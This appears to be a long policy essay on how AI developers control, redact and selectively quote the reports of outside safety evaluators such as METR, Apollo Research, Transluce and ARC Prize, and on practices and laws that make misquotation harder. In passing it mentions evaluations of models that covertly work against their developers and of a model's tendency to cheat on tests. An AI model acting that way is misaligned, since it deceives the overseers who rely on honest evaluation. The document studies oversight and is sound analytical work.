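
A developer's veto over publication is much less useful to it if the evaluator can say that the developer used it. Readers then know that a result exists, so the developer can't pass for one that never ran the test. The right to disclose that a result was cut is therefore nearly as important as the right to publish it, at least for readers suspicious enough to infer why it was cut.

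### Four kinds of agreement

Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers about which publication arrangements applied to their outside evaluators. One option was a promise to reproduce the evaluator's own report, without redactions, in the model card. That would probably do the most to prevent misquotation, because readers of the card could read the evaluator's own words. The more common agreements differ in what the developer can remove.

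| Agreement | What the developer can do | What readers can learn about cuts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole report | Block any part, including conclusions | Possibly nothing | OpenAI's standard terms in 2025 |
| Review for confidential material | Remove non-public information | Depends on whether the evaluator may disclose cuts | METR at Anthropic in October 2026 |
| Notice without approval | Read a draft and comment on it | The developer can't make any at this stage | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* |
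| Free publication after release | Reply in public | The developer can't make any | METR's reports on Chinese models with downloadable weights |

The strictest of these rules was OpenAI's usual practice a year ago. One contract excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) let an evaluator publish its work for research purposes only if the use was not commercial, the text contained no confidential information, and OpenAI had approved it in writing. Confidential information included anything the evaluator had learned from a model that was still unreleased on the planned publication date. If an evaluator found a serious danger in a model and OpenAI then shelved that model, the evaluator would therefore have needed special permission to tell anyone.

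Another excerpt made the agreement's terms confidential too, so an evaluator bound by it could not have told readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI partly solved that problem by publishing the excerpts. A third, less restrictive excerpt exempted results obtained with a publicly available version of the model if they appeared in non-commercial research.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Factual review can catch mistakes, but disputes over safety findings are often about facts, such as whether a model tried to hide something. A company that must approve the facts can therefore end up deciding which conclusions an evaluator may publish.

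### What OpenAI did with its power over METR

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report before publication. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, but METR explained in a footnote that both sides informally understood the review as a way to protect confidential information and intellectual property. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusion or its tone because of the review. It could also freely publish anything that relied only on information that was public by then.

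METR worked under a similar arrangement for GPT-5 in 2025. When a reader asked about the redactions in that report, Sato, a METR employee, listed three: details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. The checklist redactions probably matter most, because the missing wording would help readers judge how much METR relied on OpenAI's assurances.

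A list like Sato's takes a few lines and lets readers see what kind of material is missing and decide whether they care. It would be more useful in the report than in a forum comment.

These two cases are good evidence that OpenAI did not abuse its power, but weak evidence of what it would do with an alarming report. METR's conclusion about the risk from Sol was reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to block the report. An informal understanding is most likely to break down when a report could delay a launch, which would leave the evaluator with only the contract to rely on.

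### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. Each company received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

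The companies still had considerable protection, because each could leave the pilot without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. A company that saw a damaging private report could leave and look as if it had never taken part, which would have the same effect as an undisclosed veto.

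In a redaction statement near the top of the report, METR said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR judged what was important, and it acknowledged that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. The statement is therefore a good guide to whether the conclusions stand, but not to how much supporting detail the companies removed.

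METR also admitted to holding back, which shows that an evaluator with a right to publish may not use all of it. It had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful editor might cut such a claim anyway, but METR gave this as an example of how its need for good relationships had affected its work. This suggests that it might have kept a flattering claim with the same weaknesses.

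METR stands by its conclusions and disclosed these compromises voluntarily. An evaluator that made the same compromises without disclosing them would look more independent than METR.

### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outsiders should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The promises were part of a plan to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

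Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought a large say over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Stan (2026) adds in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

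Anthropic and OpenAI both gave a different account. Anthropic said its previous evaluators had chosen their own methods and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts. The accounts may be compatible, because a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions unchanged and still negotiate hard over what counts as secret.

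On October 15, Anthropic announced terms for six METR employees to work in its offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. It could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Newer evaluators have less freedom over what they publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps a right to review and approve their reports while these evaluators learn how its models work. This is partly reasonable, because a newcomer can easily mistake a fault in its own software for a flaw in the model. But a new firm will also find it hard to resist pressure, since it may need Anthropic's name on its client list. METR has an established reputation and could embarrass Anthropic by walking out. When a developer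 writes that "external evaluators" agreed with it, readers should therefore ask which evaluators it means and on what terms they worked.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI named its embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and it will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. Apollo and Transluce have disclosed their publication terms in more detail. Transluce's terms appear in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI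 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| What OpenAI can ask to remove | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
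| What the evaluator cannot publish | Anything based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can tell readers | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

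The last row is a clear improvement on the 2025 contract terms, under which an evaluator might not even have been free to describe its contract. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a finding, Apollo can at least say that evidence is missing.

The restriction on Transluce is more serious. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it could not publish a finding that this model was far more deceptive than the ones on sale. It could tell OpenAI, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but part of the wider organisation,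 so appealing to it is better than appealing to the executives alone but weaker than appealing to a regulator.

Limits on an evaluator's access also limit what it can publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

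OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process to get official statements about what they learn informally. That process could work well for simple facts, but it seems less suited to complaints from an employee who thinks management is ignoring a problem, because management would learn of the conversation and then decide whether to confirm the complaint.

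*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that doesn't help them, such as a model's tendency to cheat on tests. If the delay runs past a launch, many customers will have only the developer's own account when they choose a model.

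### Trade secrets and evidence of danger

Developers have a good case for some review of what evaluators publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Without any review, Anthropic would probably show evaluators much less. METR also considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

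Evaluators have sometimes confirmed that a developer's redactions were fair, which gives readers some assurance about text they can't see. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It judged the redactions justified on balance and found that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, against four criteria, including their scope.

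The companies also worry that embedded staff could take secrets to a rival. Reuters reported that proposed safeguards included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. Having observers present would make it harder for employees to speak frankly. The ban seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and would have to choose between them under such a ban.

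Evaluators have their own ways of preventing leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The main objection to review is that the same information is often both a secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, if a new training method makes a model much better at AI research, both rivals and anyone trying to judge the danger would want to know how it works.

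Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR shared its top-level conclusions freely, but reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, and even a safety argument if one thinks faster progress at rival companies is dangerous.

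METR included a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. It said that this table and its notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it.

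Readers of that report can learn what METR concluded but can't check most of its reasoning. They could tell if Anthropic misquoted the conclusion, but only people who had seen the evidence could tell if METR had misread it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, so it needs to know who pays METR and who can dismiss it.

### Who pays and who chooses

OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators compensation, in money or free use of its models, and says it never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline it. The promise rules out the most direct pressure, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and workspace.

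*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their arrangement, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In announcing the arrangement, Anthropic conceded that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, and said it was paying because neither source exists yet.

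A month later, Anthropic listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, and said this rules out holding shares in the company it evaluates. Accenture may well meet that condition, and it is far too big to need Anthropic's business to survive. But the people who manage the relationship would still have a large partnership to protect if the evaluators found something embarrassing.

METR takes no payment from developers, so it has to raise money from donors. In late 2025, METR (2025) said it could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. Accenture's and Anthropic's planned investments each average at least $200 million a year. If developers fund most evaluation, firms like Accenture will be able to hire many more people than METR can, and developers will have more of those firms' findings to quote.

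Declining payment doesn't make METR fully independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR as a whole would probably have to step aside if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

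The social ties are a fair concern, but METR's record suggests they have not silenced it. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". In May, METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review of part of an Anthropic risk report and explained how they differed. The second version took account of Anthropic's planned changes. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR did all of this with Anthropic's permission.

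Developers also choose which evaluators to admit. OpenAI picked its four evaluators and must approve each member of Transluce's team, whom it can screen for security problems and conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion; Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Even if a company never asks for a favourable report, it can invite back the evaluators whose work it liked, and over several years the mildest ones could come to do most of the evaluations.

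A pooled fund would address how evaluators are paid, but they would still depend on developers for access. METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but it held back some criticism of them to stay on good terms.

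## Publication practices that make misquotation harder

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still decide, within the limits of its contract, how to word its report and when to release it. Those choices can make it harder to quote the report selectively and easier to notice when someone does, though they can't guarantee fair quotation.

| Practice | Misquotation it makes harder | Main cost | Who has done it |
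|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on launch day | Most kinds, because readers can check at once | Rushed testing before release | ARC Prize on Astra, METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Writing the short summary | Dropped caveats | Negotiating the text with the developer | METR on Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Putting the interval and main caveat in the headline sentence | A rough estimate that looks exact | A longer, clumsier sentence | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
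| Naming the snapshot and harness | A score from another version of the system | Revealing details the developer may want to keep secret | ARC Prize, METR |
| Labelling verified results and setting terms for the label | An unofficial score that looks official | Running the tests and policing the label | ARC Prize |
| Registering tests when they begin | Bad results that nobody mentions | Revealing unreleased models | Medical researchers |
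| Correcting misquotations in public | Repetition of a misleading claim | Friction with the developer | LMArena on Llama 4 |

### Publishing on launch day

ARC Prize published Astra's scores under both harnesses on launch day. Buntz put both scores in a headline that day, and Willison gave both in a blog post. The New Stack, a technology site, ran them side by side a day later, according to The Next Web. The Next Web itself had compared 99.9% with 7.8%. Prompt publication helped writers who looked at ARC Prize's report, but not those who worked from OpenAI's post.

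METR released its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, the same day as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), so readers could consult an outside account of the model from the start. The report was still useful more than a month later, when eWEEK based a story on METR's range of estimates.

An evaluator can publish this early only if it has the model before release, which usually means signing a confidentiality agreement and testing in a hurry. ARC Prize doesn't promise to publish this early every time. Its testing policy allows results for an unreleased model to appear up to 30 days after the public release, and sponsors can't impose a longer delay. That deadline prevents a developer from suppressing a result, but most of the launch coverage will be over by then.

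### Writing the sentence that others will quote

OpenAI's launch post for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying the model had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The quotation doesn't mention a harness, but ARC Prize's report makes clear that the 96% came from the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI may have shortened what Kamradt supplied, but either way the evaluator's most visible statement lacked a caveat that was in its report.

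Evaluators need to take as much care over a one-sentence summary as over the full report. In a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) says it tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from a single sentence to the whole paper. Otherwise, it argues, other people would write the short versions, probably with less knowledge and care.

METR learned this partly from its own paper on time horizons. Many readers thought the paper was about all tasks, when METR meant only software tasks that a computer can score automatically. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post.

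Its report on Sol was better in this respect. A single sentence in the summary gives the lowest and highest estimates, an interval, and the reason the estimates differ. The conclusion that none of the figures is robust follows soon after. Quoting one figure without these caveats would require deliberate editing, which OpenAI did not attempt.

The text that METR and Anthropic agreed on for the Opus 5.5 system card is the closest thing to a summary that a developer must use. But Anthropic wrote its own shorter versions for the executive summary and the launch post. To prevent this, an evaluator could also ask to agree on one sentence for each of those places. This would give the developer some say over the evaluator's wording, so the evaluator should remain free to publish its own version elsewhere.

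Whoever writes the summary also influences what readers conclude, as METR acknowledges in its note. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI tools, though they had expected the tools to speed them up. METR could have opened its summary with either the slowdown or the programmers' poor estimates of how much AI helped them.

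The evidence for the second finding was stronger. The confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero at one end, but the whole interval was far from the programmers' estimates. METR also suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models. But the slowdown was awkward for METR, which had recently published research showing that AI systems were improving fast. If METR was overestimating AI, downplaying the slowdown would have led readers to overestimate it too.

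METR put the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it was a real, measured effect. It expected people to share the chart without reading anything else, so it added context to the title and subtitle, including the programmers' experience, the size and complexity of their projects, and the number of people and tasks in the study.

This seems a good rule for evaluators generally. An evaluator that replaces its result with the lesson it wants people to draw does much the same as a developer that quotes selectively, even if its motives are better. Evaluators have a stronger case for offering a judgement when the measurement has failed, as it did with Sol. METR gave its overall view of Sol's risk as well as the three estimates, so readers could see that the view didn't come from the estimates.

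### What careful wording did in health news

The best evidence that wording carries over into other people's accounts comes from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked for claims in the press releases and news stories that went further than the original paper.

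| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim, from correlational data | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

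Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the press release. But the study was observational, and some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that the result for advice failed to replicate in a later sample, while the result for causal claims has held up in several studies.

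Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggeration attracted more coverage. In all three categories, exaggerated press releases led to news coverage roughly seven percentage points more often, but chance could explain each difference. The confidence intervals extended above 20 points, so a worthwhile advantage remains possible.

A randomised trial can separate the effect of the wording from the appeal of the finding. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran one with nine British press offices, which sent them 312 press releases just before publication. They randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. They suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence for the first group, such as "may increase" for a correlation, and a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect for the second. The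 third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant synonym change. The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

| Outcome in the news | Assigned to the change | Not assigned | Final press release had the wording | Final press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
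| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

The first two columns of figures show the randomised comparison, in which only the difference for headlines was statistically significant. The last two show much larger differences, but these are correlational because press offices decided what went into the final release.

The randomised effects were small largely because the groups ended up with similar press releases. Many offices were already writing cautiously, and they rejected many of the suggestions. About 40% of the releases assigned to get a statement about cause had one when published, against 17% of the others. If such a statement makes a news story 20 percentage points more likely to include one, the 23-point gap between the groups should produce a gap of about five points in the news. The researchers found a gap of about that size, but their trial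 was too small to distinguish it from chance.

Careful wording didn't seem to make journalists less likely to cover a release. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases led to news whether or not the researchers had tried to match the claims to the evidence. For statements about cause, the figures were 53% with the suggestion and 56% without, a difference within chance.

Evaluators can make a limit more likely to be repeated by including it in the claim itself. When the press release was careful, about two-thirds of news stories had a careful main claim, but only a fifth repeated a separate caveat. For example, "completes half of software tasks that take a person five hours" should be misquoted less often than "has a five-hour time horizon" followed by a paragraph on what that means.

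These results apply most directly to journalists who read an evaluator's own report, and much less to a developer quoting a test of its own product. The press offices in the trial had volunteered, and many press officers want to describe science accurately. A company launching a model has more to gain from exaggeration, and it can ignore the evaluator's sentence, as OpenAI did with ARC Prize's lower score for Astra. The trial was also about the difference between correlation and cause, and journalists may not treat a harness or a confidence interval the same way.

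### Labels and terms of use

Naming the snapshot and harness takes the evaluator little effort. METR's report on Sol lists the versions that OpenAI supplied, the set of tasks and the agent software. ARC Prize goes further for ARC-AGI-3 by publishing each model's settings and replays of individual games, and it explains why whenever it leaves out a level of reasoning effort.

ARC Prize also certifies scores through its ARC Prize Verified programme. Companies had been announcing their own ARC-AGI scores in product launches and to raise money, but they used different data and prompts, so nobody could compare the results. A verified score has to come from ARC Prize's official process on tasks it keeps hidden.

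Only the maker of a verified system can display ARC Prize's verification badge, and only next to the verified score. The maker can change the badge's size but nothing else about it. Anyone who tests a system on the public tasks may share the score, but ARC Prize asks them to state which data they used, how they tested, and that ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. If an entrant manipulates its results, ARC Prize can remove them, announce publicly that they are invalid, and ban the entrant from future tests.

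Developers care about these scores, which gives ARC Prize some leverage. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI results in their model cards by the end of 2025. Anthropic switched to ARC Prize's own results in its Claude Opus 4.5 card, a change of the kind a verification scheme should encourage.

But the terms would not have prevented the misleading comparison in OpenAI's launch post for Astra. ARC Prize had produced both the 99.9% and the 7.8%, so OpenAI could have put a badge next to each and still compared scores from two harnesses. ARC Prize promises to label the harness in its own results but doesn't require developers to repeat the label. It could fix this by requiring anyone who quotes a verified score to name the harness and to say if a score beside it came from a different one.

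A label of that kind would also help with comparisons by other companies. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Strands' own harness, compared with the model's existing score of 30.16%. Strands openly credited its harness for the difference, so the comparison advertises the harness. A clear "not verified" next to the 99.95% would make people less likely to mistake it for Opus 5's official score.

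Verification by ARC Prize has limits. ARC Prize generally tests commercial models only if the provider's API earns more than $10 million a month, so smaller companies are mostly confined to a community leaderboard with a lighter review. It runs each test once, so a verified score doesn't show how much another run might differ. It also doesn't always follow its written policy, which caps spending at $10,000 a run. Each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000.

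AI companies also help fund ARC Prize, which discloses the donations and says they don't affect what it tests or when it publishes. When it announced its verification programme, it said a panel of academics would audit the process. Its current policy describes a high-level review by three professors, who don't check every result. This is still more outside scrutiny than most benchmarks get.

### Registers and public corrections

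A public register of tests begun would show when a developer had started a test but never published the results, which a verified label does not. Medical researchers routinely register trials. Adams and colleagues registered theirs in August 2015, and they note in their paper where its terms differ from those in the registered plan. Anyone can compare the two to check whether the researchers changed their question after seeing the results.

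AI evaluators have adopted parts of this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a public list of its evaluation reports, but the list covers only finished ones, so an evaluation that a developer cut short might never appear on it. ARC Prize has its 30-day deadline, but for an unreleased model the 30 days begin only at release, so the deadline never arrives if the developer shelves the model.

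An evaluator could avoid revealing an unreleased model in a register by filing a dated entry with a third party under a codename, then making it public when the model launches or after a fixed period. The entry would need only the planned tests, the start date and, later, whether the evaluator had finished and published. Developers would have to agree to this before testing began, and some would refuse access instead.

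Public correction is the only practice on the list that happens after a misquotation. LMArena's complaint about Meta is the clearest example, because it named the company and led to a ranking for the model Meta had actually released. ARC Prize's response to the Astra launch was milder. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", and the foundation decided to publish results from both harnesses in future. The response addressed the claim about AGI but not the mismatch in OpenAI's table, which The Next Web explained.

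Evaluators can also misstate their own results. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote in a post that Astra scored 66% on the Standard harness, but the published table lists 62.7%.

Misquotations are also harder to correct when the page keeps changing. Fortune (2026) could trace the edits to OpenAI's launch post because an internet archive had saved at least six copies by 5:20 on the afternoon of the launch. The Next Web reported that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published post gave 99.9%, the result from a lower effort setting. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that companies should say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure. Until they do, evaluators should save a dated copy of the page before objecting to it.

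Some evidence suggests that publicity changes behaviour. Bratton and colleagues compared press releases from the six months after Sumner's study appeared with those from the same months a year earlier. Among releases about correlational research, the share that overstated cause fell from 28% to 13%. The confidence interval for the change barely excluded no effect, and the rate in 2011 had been 19%, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which could be chance. The researchers calculated that it should have fallen from around 30% to 22% if journalists repeat the overstatement in about 70% of overstated releases and overstate about 15% of the others.

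That study was about publicizing the habits of a whole profession, and the universities involved had little reason to resist. Naming one company for one misleading table is more pointed, and the company might respond by working with a different evaluator.

### Four templates for reporting

The practices so far concern single reports, but several groups have also proposed templates that list the facts every report should state. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances of an evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers chemical and biological tests in detail. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's results. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* is a separate project that builds its records automatically from published sources.

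| | Audit Cards | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it demands | Who the evaluators were, what they tested, how, with what access, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work | The model version and safeguards, number of runs, uncertainty, human comparison, and what result would have changed the conclusion | Each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting, plus any outside risk assessment and a way to challenge claims | The settings behind each score, who reported it, and whether it is comparable with others |
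| Misquotation it best exposes | An outside review that sounds more independent than it was | A safety conclusion without its caveats | An outside assessment that the developer leaves out | A comparison between unlike scores |
| How existing reports did | 0.86 out of 2 on average | At best 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a single test | No outside assessment in the cards for OLMo 2 or Qwen3 | Median record 10.7% complete |

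Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on the six kinds of context and on whether they included justifications, assumptions and limitations. They gave 2 for full information, 1 for a little and 0 for none. The average was 1.25 for what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how evaluators were chosen and paid. None of the reports described what would make its findings obsolete.

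Outside evaluators' seven reports averaged about 1.0, only slightly above the 0.8 average for developers' thirteen, and all seven scored zero on integrity. METR's practice has improved since then, as the note on independence in its Sol report shows. Staufer and colleagues scored only how much a report disclosed, so a careless evaluation could score well if its report described it fully.

STREAM has the same limit, since it measures the quality of the reporting and not of the tests. If some details could help an attacker, it suggests that the developer show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the model report, so that readers get an outsider's words without the dangerous material.

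Dhar and colleagues filled in their template for real models, which shows how much a short card depends on what the developer has already published. For a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba, they could list eleven capability tests but had no metric for six of them, and the sections for safety tests and outside assessments were empty. Empty rows are useful because they show readers what is missing. However, the card has no column for confidence intervals, so a developer could complete it and still make a rough score look exact.

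*Evaluation Cards* examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of model-test combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had given 16.6% of these settings and developers none. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers have no second report to check most scores against. The exact percentages depend on automatic extraction, which may miss details that developers explained in prose.

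The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*, from the same project, advises reporters to check whether the developer or an outsider produced a score, to cite a dated record instead of a launch post, and to treat a blank as "not reported" rather than a failure. Instead of "Model X is the best", it suggests saying that the model has the highest self-reported score on a named benchmark and that no independent results are available.

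The four projects show what reports leave out, but none has shown that its template changes how developers or journalists quote results. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers are short of time and often read evaluation reports at a high level. A complete template could therefore improve the full report without changing the one sentence most people see. It would still help critics who check the report catch a misleading sentence.

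### Stating how much an audit could establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a much shorter label, one of four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The lowest, AAL-1, corresponds to the best of current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. At the highest level, AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They accept that nobody can yet audit at the top two levels.

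Each audit report would state its level, scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It would also list the assumptions behind its findings, and a finding would lapse automatically once its assumptions were no longer true. For example, a major change to the model could invalidate a finding, and a developer that kept quoting it would be quoting something the auditor had withdrawn.

Developers might be more likely to keep a stated audit level than a long caveat when they quote an evaluation, because the level takes only a few characters. When Anthropic wrote that "external testing" of one generation of its models had supported its conclusions, adding "AAL-1" would have warned informed readers that the outside testers had probably relied heavily on the company. But readers would have to know the scale, and a developer could exploit those who don't. "Audited to AAL-2" sounds like a grade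 for the model, but it describes the audit, and a dangerous model could get a very thorough audit. The level should therefore always appear with the auditor's conclusion, and the terms of use should require this.

Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from a larger market for audits. They have also seen first-hand how developers use their findings.

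## Laws and rules on quoting test results

A developer can ignore a template or an evaluator's preferred wording, but it must follow advertising law. Selective quotations are usually accurate word for word, so a ban on false statements alone would do little to stop them. US consumer law has prohibited more than false statements for at least 75 years.

In the 1940s the magazine *Reader's Digest* asked a laboratory to test seven leading brands of cigarettes. The laboratory concluded that the brands hardly differed and that harmfulness was no reason to choose one over another. Old Gold came lowest in nicotine, tars and resins, by a trivial margin. Its maker, P. Lorillard, advertised that an impartial test had found Old Gold lowest, and told people which page of the magazine to turn to.

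The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Lorillard to stop, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order in *P. Lorillard Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1950). The judges objected that Lorillard had printed a small part of the article in a way that reversed its meaning, not that it had left out the rest. They wrote that "to tell less than the whole truth" was a well-known method of deception. They also thought few people would look up the article, so a link to an evaluator's full report would be a weak defence for a misleading summary.

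The FTC reopened the case for new evidence in 1945, and the court ruled in December 1950. *Reader's Digest* responded much sooner. According to *Time*, it sent a five-page rebuttal to some nine million families after eleven months.

### The FTC's test for deception

In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) set out the test for deception that it still uses. A representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled or that the company intended to mislead.

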